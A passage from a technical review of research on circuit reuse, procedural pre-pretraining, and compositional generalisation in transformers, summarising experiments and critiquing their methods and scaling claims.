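Merullo and colleagues chose these tasks because both require the model to copy one item from a list of candidates, even though they look unrelated. Path patching showed that the model handles them in similar ways. Some heads, including induction heads, detect a repeated word, such as the second "Tom" or the second "pen". In the name task, inhibition heads then steer later heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, content-gathering heads pass on which object the question is about. Finally, mover heads attend to one of the candidates and copy it into the answer.

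Of the 32 heads that were important in at least one task, 25 (78%) were important in both. Three inhibition heads and a negative mover head (which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to) were important only in the name task, and three content-gathering heads only in the colour task.

Despite this overlap, GPT-2 Medium always preferred the correct name but gave the correct colour only 49.6% of the time. When it was wrong, it chose one of the other two listed colours. The inhibition heads were active on the colour task too, but they attended to all the colours instead of only the wrong ones.

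Merullo and colleagues forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes. Accuracy was 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and 78.1% when they changed only the negative mover head.

The experimenters had to specify the wrong colours for the heads, so these figures don't measure what the model can do alone. The gain from the negative mover is unsurprising, because that head lowers the probability of any colour it is made to attend to. The effect of the inhibition heads further along the circuit is better evidence of a shared role. When the experimenters changed these heads, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name task, and their contribution to the correct answer roughly tripled.

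Nainani and colleagues later found that the name circuit also persists when the prompt changes, with some extra connections (reviewed in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, 2026).

### Whole components and single neurons

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* examines reuse more broadly, in five language models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters and on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and school science questions. An example's circuit is the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores on that example. A task's circuit is the set of components that appear in at least half of the circuits for 1,000 examples of the task. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, so it measures consistency within one task.

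The study does this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the components, and once with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. It then ablates each task's circuit and compares the damage with the damage from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

| Unit and method | Median reuse within a task | Extra accuracy lost from ablating a task's own circuit instead of another's |
|---|---|---|
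| Whole components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Whole components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Networks use the same whole components across different examples of a task, but these components are nearly as important to other tasks. Individual neurons are much more specific to one task, but few of them recur across its examples.

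High reuse doesn't guarantee that a circuit matters. On Boolean logic, the models used mostly the same components for every example, yet ablating those components hurt performance little more than ablating random ones. Four of the five models answered only 57% to 72% of these true-or-false problems correctly, so they may not have had much of a circuit for solving them.

The study also tracked component reuse during the pretraining of OLMo-2-1B. Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. If models improved mainly by applying the same components more consistently, we would expect reuse to rise. However, the study tracked only one model, and its accuracy was near chance for most of pretraining, so it isn't clear whether the decline affected what the model could do.

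### Why the unit of analysis changes the answer

An MLP block in one of these models contains thousands of neurons. Suppose addition depends on 80 neurons in every block and Boolean logic depends on a different 80. The two tasks would then share every block but no neurons. Removing a block would break both tasks, even though learning to add would not have helped the network with logic.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. Much of the overlap therefore seems to come from components that almost any task needs.

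This makes overlap weaker evidence of a shared method, but it is less of a problem for Merullo and colleagues' result. They counted only attention heads, and they tested what the shared heads do. They also cite a circuit for comparing numbers in the smaller GPT-2 that shares essentially no heads with the name circuit.

Comparing the top-scoring neurons can also cause the opposite error, missing a computation that different inputs share. Networks can represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which is called superposition. The same computation might then rely most on different neurons for different inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tried to avoid this problem in one model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features. Circuits made of these features were only slightly more consistent than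 circuits made of neurons.

Networks reuse neurons across tasks when the underlying computation is clearly the same. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons that language models use for arithmetic in symbols, computer code and word problems. The overlap among all three formats was greatest for the few highest-ranked neurons and fell as the comparison included lower-ranked ones. This suggests that the formats share a small core of neurons, while other neurons are specific to each format.

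### One head in several roles

A shared head can also behave differently from one task to another. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) looks at heads that represent which task a prompt calls for. Two styles of prompt for the same task shared 73% of these heads on average, and the shared heads produced the same outputs for both. When different tasks used the same head, its outputs often differed.

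Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, changed the task inside a model while keeping the text the same. Each prompt listed which arrows existed between points A, B and C, then asked about one, such as the arrow from A to B. They edited the model's early activations to resemble those for a question about the arrow from B to C. The model then answered that question, and the same later attention heads responded to the fact about the arrow from B to C.

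Whether these heads kept their role depends on how we describe it. Their output no longer carried information about the arrow from A to B, but it still carried information about whichever arrow the model's internal state selected. Such a flexible role would be useful on new tasks, but a list of shared heads doesn't show whether their role is flexible or fixed.

### Arithmetic in digits and in words

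If reuse helps networks generalise, circuit overlap should predict how well they do on unfamiliar versions of a problem. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in 13 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, using sums such as "44 + 22" and the same sums written in words. They defined a model's circuit as the 1% of its MLP neurons with the highest attribution scores.

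| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Random circuits of this size would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is well above chance. The correlations across models could partly reflect general ability, since a better model might have both higher overlap and higher accuracy. But within individual models, too, the more a problem written in words engaged the digit circuit, the more likely the model was to solve it, with a median correlation of 0.38 in English.

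How much a model engaged the digit circuit predicted failure better than success. When the model barely engaged the circuit, it almost always got the answer wrong, but when it did engage it, it could still fail for other reasons.

De Varda and colleagues also patched the digit circuit. They gave a model a sum with its plus and minus signs swapped, then overwrote the circuit's activations with those from the original sum. This moved the model back towards its original answer, most strongly on the problems it solved correctly. Overwriting random neurons had a much weaker effect. The circuit therefore influences the answers, but the experiment doesn't show that engaging it more strongly would correct the wrong ones.

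The circuit measure can be computed without the correct answers, and so can a simpler measure, the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two explained about the same share of the variation in correctness in English (11.0% for the circuit measure and 11.9% for entropy), but entropy explained much more in Spanish (20.4%, compared with 5.3%).

### The Circuit Alignment Score

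In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) use circuits to predict which image classifiers will do best on a new kind of picture. Their main benchmark, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes of object, including dogs and guitars. They train on three of these domains and test on the fourth.

They started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, froze the weights and trained only a final classifier and small added modules called adapters. For each class in each domain, they ablated the adapter neurons one at a time and kept those that most affected the score for that class. In vision transformers, they did the same with attention heads. They connected two units in successive layers if ablating the earlier one changed the later one. This gave one graph for each class in each domain.

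A graph kernel then rates the similarity of two graphs from 0 to 1, in the main version by counting the small tree-shaped patterns they share. Let Sᵢⱼ be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in another. With c classes, the Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is

CAS = (1/c) Σᵢ Sᵢᵢ − (1/(c(c−1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Sᵢⱼ

Suppose the two classes are dogs and guitars. The dog circuits for photographs and paintings have a similarity of 0.9, the guitar circuits have 0.7, and the two comparisons of a dog circuit with a guitar circuit give 0.3 and 0.2. The score is the average within classes minus the average between them, 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. Without the subtraction, a network that used the same general-purpose parts for everything would get a high score.

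Banerjee and colleagues calculated the average score between pairs of training domains for 48 classifiers, one for each combination of four architectures, four training objectives and three forms of regularisation. This average had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the unseen domain, compared with 0.58 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), the best measure of similarity between activations.

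Ordinary accuracy on held-out images from the training domains was a stronger baseline than CKA, with a correlation of 0.73. On DomainNet, a larger benchmark with 345 classes, the correlations were 0.79 for CAS and 0.62 for ordinary accuracy. The circuits seem to add information, but less than the comparison with CKA suggests.

### What the score needs and assumes

Banerjee and colleagues' method needs labelled images from at least two training domains, sorted by domain, although they describe it as predicting from a network's weights alone. It needs no images from the new domain. With only one training domain there is nothing to compare, and the correlation fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. To apply the method to a language model's corpus, someone would first have to divide the text into suitable domains and classes.

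The training domains also have to separate the relevant feature from others that correlate with it. If shape and colour go together in all of them, as with the round red objects, a network that sorts by colour can have stable circuits and a high score but still fail in the new domain.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking becomes more reliable as the number of domains, M, increases. If two networks' average scores over all possible domains differ by m, and this difference varies between domains with variance σ², the probability of ranking them in the wrong order is at most

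σ² / (M · m²)

When σ equals m, this probability is at most one third with three domains. The proof assumes that the domains are drawn independently and at random from all the domains the network might be given. Three hand-picked styles of picture don't meet this assumption.

The theorem also concerns only the ranking by CAS. To turn it into a ranking by accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume monotonicity, meaning that a network with higher average accuracy across domains always has a higher average CAS. They don't prove this, but they argue that a network with perfect accuracy in every domain must keep its circuits for each class stable and distinct if the domains share some inputs. However, their argument doesn't rule out such a network performing the same computation with different units in different domains, which CAS is designed to penalise.

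In experiments testing the assumption, the correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.93 depending on the unseen domain. The assumption therefore seems to hold approximately, but the theorem adds little independent support, because its step from circuits to accuracy relies on the same correlations.

The experiments do not show that stable circuits cause the higher accuracy. Ordinary training gave low circuit alignment scores and low accuracy. Invariant risk minimisation, which encourages a network to use features that work equally well in all its training domains, gave the highest of both. It could have improved each separately. The correlation between alignment and accuracy stayed above 0.9 among networks with the same architecture, but the experiments did not vary alignment while holding the rest of the training fixed.

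The result may also depend on how researchers extract the circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) compares circuits extracted for ImageNet classes with circuits extracted from shifted images of the same classes. The two sets of circuits overlapped more when the extraction method left out components that were sensitive to the shift.

### From shared circuits to success on new data

When two circuits overlap, the same parts of the network are involved in both tasks. That can be enough to make a useful prediction, especially of failure. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) also finds that models generalise better to longer or differently structured problems when they use a consistent circuit across subtasks. But GPT-2 Medium had most of the right heads for the colour task and still failed half the time, because some of them received a poor signal.

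Only intervening on a network while it processes the new data can show that the shared parts produce the answer. In the experiments with parentheses, Li and colleagues made every attention head spread its attention evenly. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on new strings changed substantially, and the two changes had a correlation of only 0.24. Some one-layer networks judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. They couldn't have been following that rule on familiar strings, because it gives many wrong answers there. A circuit with no visible effect on familiar data can therefore determine what a network does on new data.

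Knowing which internal features play a causal role in a model's answers also seems to help predict which of its OOD answers will be correct. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found that these features predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to their causal role.

Researchers can't tell which training data produced a circuit by patching and ablating a finished network. GPT-2's training text contained many names and colours, so its mover heads could have developed from either, or from something else. To show that a network learned a circuit from one kind of data and used it on another, researchers have to control the training, for instance by pretraining on artificial sequences that contain neither names nor colours and transferring the resulting attention layers to a new network.

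## Does training on abstract symbol sequences help with language and code?

Procedural data lets researchers control where a circuit comes from. It consists of sequences generated by a simple, explicit algorithm, such as balanced brackets or a list of numbers repeated in order. The symbols don't refer to anything. Researchers train one network briefly on these sequences and then on ordinary text, and compare it with an otherwise identical network trained only on the text. They call the extra stage procedural pretraining, or pre-pretraining because it comes before ordinary pretraining.

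The symbol sequences contain no facts or vocabulary in common with text, so neither can explain any improvement in what a network later learns from text. Most experiments also replace the network's embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) with new random ones before training on text, since a bracket has no counterpart among English words. Any benefit must then come through the remaining weights, mainly those in the attention and MLP layers. These weights might contain a reusable circuit, such as one that looks up an earlier token, or they might just have a size that makes later training easier. The benefit is evidence of circuit reuse only if experiments rule out the effect of weight size.

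### Early experiments

Zhang and colleagues, in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2024), pretrained models on elementary cellular automata, the family of rules that Finzi and colleagues later used to test epiplexity. The gains on simple reasoning tasks were marginal but consistent, according to Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*. (This is a different group from the developers of ADO.)

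Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) pretrained models on data generated by recurrent networks with random weights. According to Lee, Han and colleagues' *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), these models learned faster during fine-tuning. In the theoretical part of the work, Bloem treats such pretraining as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that averages over all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. On this view, a network trained on the output of many random computations is better prepared for patterns in general.

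Hu and colleagues found a larger effect in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025). They first trained a billion-parameter model on sequences of many kinds of bracket, in which every opening bracket is eventually closed but pairs can cross, as in "( [ ) ]". The model then needed 33% fewer tokens of text to reach the ordinary model's loss. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's final loss was only about 0.6% lower than the ordinary model's. The two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a lot of text.

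The 33% figure came from a single run, as Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) point out in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*. They repeated the experiment in six European languages with three random seeds. For their smallest models, they tested 48 combinations of language, bracket data and tokenizer. The brackets reduced the amount of text needed with all three seeds in 20 combinations and increased it with all three in 6. In the other 22, whether the brackets helped or hurt depended on the seed. English had the most reliable results, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations.

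### Finding one item among thirty

Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause of such gains in very small transformers, with two layers and four attention heads per layer. In one task, the input was 30 pairs of markers and values followed by one of the markers, and the network had to output the matching value. Networks trained only on this task were right 11% of the time, compared with 98% for networks that first trained on nested brackets of four kinds and then received the same training on the task.

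Controls tested whether symbol frequencies or weight sizes alone could explain the benefit. Shuffling the symbols within each procedural sequence keeps their frequencies but destroys their order, and networks trained on shuffled sequences did no better than ordinary ones. Shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which changes their arrangement but not their sizes, removed the benefit on every task except sorting, where part of it remained. Adding random noise to the weights also gradually reduced the benefit.

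Procedural pretraining also produced attention heads that focused on a few tokens. When Jiang and colleagues forced heads in ordinary networks to focus just as strongly, those networks still did much worse, so the pretrained networks must also have learned which tokens to attend to.

They then transferred only some of the layers and gave the rest new random weights. The table shows accuracy on the look-up task.

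| Procedural data | All layers | Attention only | MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets, four kinds | 98.3% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
| Copying a list | 18.8% | 99.0% | 7.0% |
| Reversing a list | 33.3% | 98.6% | 7.3% |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9% | 88.9% | 8.3% |

The attention layers learned something useful from the three list tasks, but the MLPs trained with them reduced the benefit. When the training data was brackets, the two kinds of layer were useful only together. So the same ability can depend on different parts of the network when it is learned from different data.

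Procedural pretraining could also do harm. Networks that first learned to copy lists reached 20% accuracy at sorting, compared with 83% for ordinary networks.

### From symbols to text and code

Jiang and colleagues tested language, code and mathematics using networks about the size of the smallest GPT-2. Training first on an extra 2.1 million procedural tokens, equal to 0.1% to 0.3% of the data that followed, clearly improved results in all three domains. In a second comparison, the networks with this pretraining matched those without it using only 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

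More procedural training did not always improve transfer. For two of the tasks, removing duplicates and merging two lists, the networks that later did best on web text had an intermediate loss on the procedural data, and those with a lower loss did worse. For sorting, lower procedural loss always went with better transfer. Loss on the procedural data is therefore an unreliable guide to later performance on web text.

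The improvements on standard benchmarks were small. Zero-shot accuracy on HellaSwag, where guessing gives 25%, rose from 27.6% to 28.3%. The controls with shuffled sequences and shuffled weights were run on the tiny networks and their artificial tasks. They make it likely that a real computation carried over to the look-up task, but they don't establish what improved the learning of English.

### Neural cellular automata

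Brackets and sorted lists offer little variety. Lee and colleagues wanted data with many different rules and adjustable complexity, so they chose neural cellular automata. Each automaton is a 12-by-12 grid of cells, each in one of ten colours. A small neural network with random weights computes a cell's next colour from the cell and its eight neighbours, and all the cells update together. The grid is cut into two-by-two patches, each patch becomes a token, and successive grids form one long sequence.

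Every sequence comes from a different random rule, so memorising rules helps little. To predict the next grid, a transformer has to work out the sequence's rule from the earlier grids.

Some random rules freeze the grid almost at once. To remove these, Lee and colleagues compressed each sequence with gzip, a common file-compression program, and kept only those whose compressed size was at least half the original. This filters roughly for complexity but doesn't measure epiplexity, because pure noise would pass easily.

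Transformers were trained first on 164 million automaton tokens and then on ordinary data. The table gives the final perplexity (lower is better) of 1.6-billion-parameter models that had different first stages of equal length.

| Main training data | No first stage | Automata | Nested brackets | Web text (C4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 |
| Mathematical web pages | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 |
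| Code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 |

Training on sequences generated by automata lowered perplexity by about 6% in a model with 3 billion parameters that was also trained on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages. The model reached the final perplexity of a model trained without those sequences 1.6 times as fast.

Training first on the automata beat training first on 1.6 billion tokens of real text, nearly ten times as much data. The comparison is suspect because, surprisingly, a first stage of web text made no difference to later learning of web text. The first stage in these experiments was a separate training run, which may partly explain why the extra text seemed useless. When Stern and colleagues ran a similar text control, they found that resetting the optimiser between the stages made the final loss worse, so they used one continuous schedule instead.

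Gains on reasoning tasks were modest. With 32 attempts per problem, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a selection of varied reasoning tasks, training on the automata raised accuracy from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but made no difference with one. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, there was no significant gain over ordinary training.

The best level of complexity depended on whether the model was next trained on web text or code. For web text, the least compressible automata worked best, with output that compressed to more than 50% of its original size. For code, the best automata produced output that compressed to between 30% and 40%. Web text itself is also less compressible than code, shrinking to 60–70% of its size, compared with about 32% for code. Lee and colleagues suggest matching the complexity of the artificial data to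 the target. This is a reasonable guess rather than an established rule, because they tested only a few complexity bands and two kinds of target, but the results do count against the idea that more complex data always teaches more.

### Attention or MLPs?

To see which layers mattered, Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network after the automaton stage. Resetting the attention layers hurt later learning of both web text and code the most. Keeping the MLPs made no real difference for code and hurt learning of web text.

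Jiang and colleagues had also found that attention mattered most for pure code, but for web text, transferring only the MLPs worked better than transferring only the attention layers or transferring everything. The two groups used different procedural data, which may explain why their results differ. Either way, the evidence doesn't support a general division in which attention holds the reusable computations and MLPs hold the rest.

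There is direct evidence that the networks learned one reusable computation in the automaton stage. Before any training on text, they had 22 times as many heads with the attention pattern of an induction head as networks with random weights. However, networks trained on text develop induction heads anyway, so the advantage could be temporary.

### A better starting point

A network also needs suitable initial weights to train well, and a first stage of training on almost any data might improve them. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*. They trained small models on artificial grammars, cellular automata, piano music, protein sequences or random numbers, and then on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. Grammars and music helped most, and the best models needed only about 60% of the usual number of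 tokens. But even random numbers, which have no structure to learn, gave a small but consistent improvement.

The attention weights of models that had learned grammars or music changed less during the language stage. Across the kinds of data, smaller changes correlated with larger improvements in loss (r = 0.96). This fits the idea that some of what the models had learned was already useful for language. Training on random numbers didn't reduce the change, so its benefit probably had another source.

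Lee and colleagues tested two ways to initialise a network without training it on automata. One gave the new network's weights the same simple statistics as the weights of an automaton-trained network. The other, mimetic initialisation, uses a formula to set the attention weights so that they imitate patterns seen in trained transformers. In a model with 400 million parameters, training on automata first lowered perplexity from 17.83 to 16.32, while the two alternatives lowered it only to 17.77 and 17.81.

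Neither control tests the scale of the initial embeddings, which turned out to matter most. Stern and colleagues repeated one of the automaton experiments and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. Changing the standard deviation of the initial embeddings from 1 to 0.02 then improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, more than the automata had, and made the two kinds of model indistinguishable. The original gain had therefore depended on comparison with a poorly initialised model. They didn't search again for the best amount of automaton data, though, so a smaller benefit could remain.

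Stern and colleagues also ran experiments with 336-million-parameter models, tuning the settings separately for each method. Training first on automata or bracket sequences still helped when only 50 or 100 million tokens of text followed, even compared with the best-initialised ordinary model, but the advantage disappeared with a billion tokens. Better initialisation therefore explains the gains with a billion tokens of text but not all of the gains with less, where the networks do seem to learn something useful from the symbols.

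These comparisons gave the pretrained models extra computation. When Stern and colleagues held computation fixed, spending part of it on artificial data never gave a lower loss on text than spending all of it on text. This was true even when training only on text meant repeating the same 100 million tokens, and also for an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens. Veitsman and colleagues also found that extra English text in the first stage worked far better than any of the symbols.

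Stern and colleagues also found that models started losing their ability to predict the artificial data as soon as training on text began. They take this as a sign that the network overwrites what it learned, which would undermine any explanation based on reuse. This isn't certain, because a network could stop predicting brackets well and still use the same look-up mechanism on words. Mixing artificial data into every batch preserved the ability but didn't significantly improve performance on text.

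### Larger models and the role of retrieval

The largest experiments, however, showed a benefit. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters and measured accuracy on ten benchmarks. In models with 3 billion parameters, a first stage of training on crossing brackets raised average accuracy by 1.3 points, compared with only 0.2 for a first stage of ordinary text. The advantage was still 1.2 to 1.6 points after 100 billion tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 0.6 points.

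Yamaguchi and colleagues found that models trained on artificial data became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text, in all 12 combinations of model size and training corpus. The models did not consistently improve at choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, although Hu and colleagues had suggested that brackets prepare a network for grammar because sentences also contain nested parts. The three kinds of artificial data that helped all require a network to find a particular earlier position, such as the opening bracket that matches a closing one.

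Training on removing duplicates, which only requires tracking which symbols have appeared, lowered average accuracy by 7.2 points. This is the strongest evidence that the content of the artificial data matters, since all the first stages had the same number of steps. It is also hard to reconcile with Jiang and colleagues' finding that the same task helped with language. One possible explanation is the amount of training. Jiang and colleagues used a few million tokens of the task, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion (500 steps at their batch size), and too much training on this task had already made transfer worse in the smaller experiments.

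Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary weight initialisation, and most of their results come from single runs. Stern and colleagues did vary initialisation and found no consistent benchmark gains, but their models had fewer than a billion parameters. Nobody has yet tested the larger models against a well-initialised baseline, which would settle the disagreement.

### Is lower loss on text a form of OOD generalisation?

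The networks in these experiments are tested on text from the same source as their training text, so lower final loss is not OOD generalisation in the strict sense. The distribution changes between the two stages of training, from symbol sequences to text. The experiments therefore measure transfer as fine-tuning does, by how well a network learns something new. The second stage is short in ordinary fine-tuning, but here it can be several hundred times as long as the first, and most of what the finished network has learned comes from text.

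In a more direct test, Lee and colleagues trained a network only on automata and measured its loss on text, after replacing the words with automaton tokens so that the network could process them. The loss fell for a while and then rose again. Training on text had the same temporary effect on the loss for automata. Since the words had become arbitrary symbols, shared subject matter can't explain the effect, and the network could only have been using patterns such as repetition. The effect is small, but it is OOD generalisation in the strict sense.

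A lower loss on text also doesn't necessarily mean better performance on other measures. Veitsman and colleagues found that none of their non-language data reliably improved scores on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge, even where the loss clearly fell. The differences may have been too small for the tests to detect.

### What should happen at much larger scale?

The answer depends on whether the first stage saves a fixed amount of text or a fixed proportion of it. In the power law used to estimate epiplexity, the removable part of the loss after D tokens is (D₀/D)^β. If the first stage is worth S extra tokens of text, the removable loss becomes

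(D₀/(D + S))^β

but if it makes every later token worth c tokens, the removable loss becomes

(D₀/(c·D))^β

With β = 0.285, the value Finzi and colleagues used for text, a fixed saving of a billion tokens lowers the removable loss by 2.7% after 10 billion tokens and by only 0.003% after 10 trillion. Learning 1.6 times as fast lowers it by about 12.5% at any scale.

We would expect a fixed saving if the first stage only teaches look-up mechanisms that ordinary text also teaches, just later. Stern and colleagues' results fit this, since the benefit had disappeared by a billion tokens. By contrast, Lee and colleagues found that the speed advantage grew from 1.3 to 1.6 times as they increased the model from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters and the training data along with it.

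The figures of Jiang and colleagues fall in between. When they moved to a model with 1.3 billion parameters and ten times as much web text, the saving rose from about 0.3 billion tokens to 2.1 billion, but fell from 45% to 34% as a proportion. Large language models now train on tens of trillions of tokens, at least a hundred times as many as in any of these experiments. The benefit could persist at that scale if artificial data taught a computation that networks learn badly from text, however much of it they train on. But so far the best-supported candidate for what artificial data teaches is retrieval, which networks learn quite well from text.

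## Why do networks fail on new combinations of things they know?

Networks learn to look up facts quite easily, but many questions need two look-ups in a row. To name the birthplace of Barack Obama's spouse without writing out intermediate steps, a network must find "Michelle Obama" and then use that name to find "Chicago". If it could run the same look-up circuit twice, it could answer any such question whose two facts it knew.

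Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested whether transformers learn to do this. They invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts, using 200 relations analogous to "spouse" or "birthplace". They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the facts and on about 270,000 two-step questions. These questions used only 95% of the facts, so the other 2,000 appeared in training only on their own.

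The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it could answer at most 9.2% of new questions about the 95%. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them, which is another case of grokking. But on questions that combined two of the reserved facts, its accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps. Using larger networks or more entities did not change this.

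### Why each fact needs a second copy

Wang and colleagues traced the computation by patching activations and checking which token each intermediate vector most resembled. When the input is "Barack Obama", "spouse", "birthplace", the first five layers look up the spouse and store "Michelle Obama" in the vector at the position of "spouse". The vector at "birthplace" stores only the relation. The last three layers combine the two and look up "Chicago".

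Information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones. By the time the network has identified "Michelle Obama", the layers that hold its facts about her have already run, so the upper layers need their own copy of the fact that she was born in Chicago.

Training produces this copy only for some facts. The lower layers can answer a direct question, such as where Michelle Obama was born, so a copy higher up wouldn't reduce the loss. It helps only if the fact serves as the second step of a training question, and the reserved facts never did. On the questions that the network got wrong, Wang and colleagues found both the intermediate entity and the second relation in the fifth layer. The first look-up had therefore worked, but the second failed because the upper layers had no copy of the fact it needed.

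A second copy of the other 95% of facts requires storing at most 38,000 facts, far fewer than the 270,000 answers the network would otherwise memorise. Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument therefore explains why the network eventually forms this copy.

The same kind of transformer succeeded at comparing two people's ages. After grokking, it could do this even for people whose ages had appeared in training only as separate facts. This task also requires two facts, but neither look-up depends on the result of the other. The lower layers retrieve both ages at the same time, and the upper layers only have to compare the two numbers.

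### Using the same layers twice

If the missing copy causes the failure, letting the upper layers use the lower layers' weights should fix it. Wang and colleagues gave the last four layers the same weights as the first four, and the network did learn to combine the reserved facts, though much later than it learned to combine the others. This result is better evidence for the explanation than the tracing alone, because it confirms a prediction.

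*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied looped transformers, which run one block of layers several times. A four-layer block never succeeded on the reserved facts when it ran once. It succeeded after about 7,000 passes over the training data when it ran twice, and after about 2,000 when it ran four times. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which uses as much computation as four layers run twice, never succeeded. It found the intermediate entity but couldn't complete the second step.

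The ordinary network also learned to answer new questions about familiar combinations, so good performance on those questions doesn't show whether a circuit will be available elsewhere. Architecture matters far more here than in the loss-to-loss curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, where replacing Llama with Mamba had little effect. Their benchmarks didn't separately test facts that had never appeared in combination, and neither architecture reuses its layers.

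Looping also helped with longer chains. When Kohli and colleagues ran the block more times than in training, networks could answer questions with more steps than they had trained on. But running it too many times made the answers worse, which limited how many steps the networks could handle.

Shared weights don't guarantee success. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes a looped transformer that fitted all its training facts and two-step chains but was far from perfect on new chains, even though the intermediate entity was available before the second run. One possible reason is that the block doesn't treat its two kinds of input alike. In the first run, it receives "Michelle Obama" as a token embedding, but in the second it receives a vector it computed itself.

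### Do the circuits work on new facts?

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network that has grokked two-step questions can apply the same circuit to facts it learns later. They trained transformers with shared weights on facts arranged as in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

With the usual training questions, a network took about a million steps to become reliable on the reserved facts. A second network was also trained on questions that paired each reserved fact with an ordinary one, with reserved facts appearing in both the first and second positions. It needed at most 300,000 steps and reached its answers the same way, by finding the intermediate entity. He et al. conclude that grokking gradually connects more facts to a path the network already uses for familiar ones, rather than giving it a new way to reason. However, the faster network had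 seen every reserved fact as part of some combination, so its test was easier.

When the extra questions used the reserved facts only in the second position, accuracy again rose late in training, as in grokking. But this network reached its answers without first finding the intermediate entity. So a late rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a network has learned the two-step circuit.

He and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on 2,000 new facts, together with some of the old facts and two-step questions about them. The networks that found the intermediate entity could often use a new fact for the first step almost immediately. They failed when the second step needed the new fact, even though they had found the right entity. The network without this circuit learned the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones.

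The failure on the second step is surprising, because a network with shared weights can use the same stored fact in both steps. The format mismatch suggested above would explain the failure, since fine-tuning teaches the network to retrieve a new fact from a token embedding, but He and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also didn't test ordinary transformers.

### Writing out the steps

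A language model can avoid both problems by writing "Michelle Obama" before it answers. The name then enters the first layer as an ordinary token, and the lower layers can look up her birthplace as if the question had named her. Writing out intermediate steps like this, called chain-of-thought reasoning, lets a network apply one learned step as many times as a problem requires.

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) analyses how errors build up when a model has seen the same number of examples of each step a task requires, but never a complete chain. It proves that the expected loss on the final answer is at most the sum of the expected losses on the individual steps, multiplied by a factor proportional to the number of tokens per step.

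The proof starts from the fact that when a model's most probable token is wrong, the correct token has a probability of at most one half. The loss on that token is then at least ln 2, or about 0.69, so the average loss over a step of k tokens is at least 0.69/k. A low average loss therefore limits how often steps can go wrong. Every step before the first mistake in a chain is correct, so it is enough to count mistakes that follow correct steps. If steps are one token long and the average loss is 0.005, each step fails at most about 0.7% of the time, and a chain of ten steps fails at most about 7% of the time. With five-token steps, the limit for the chain rises to about 36%.

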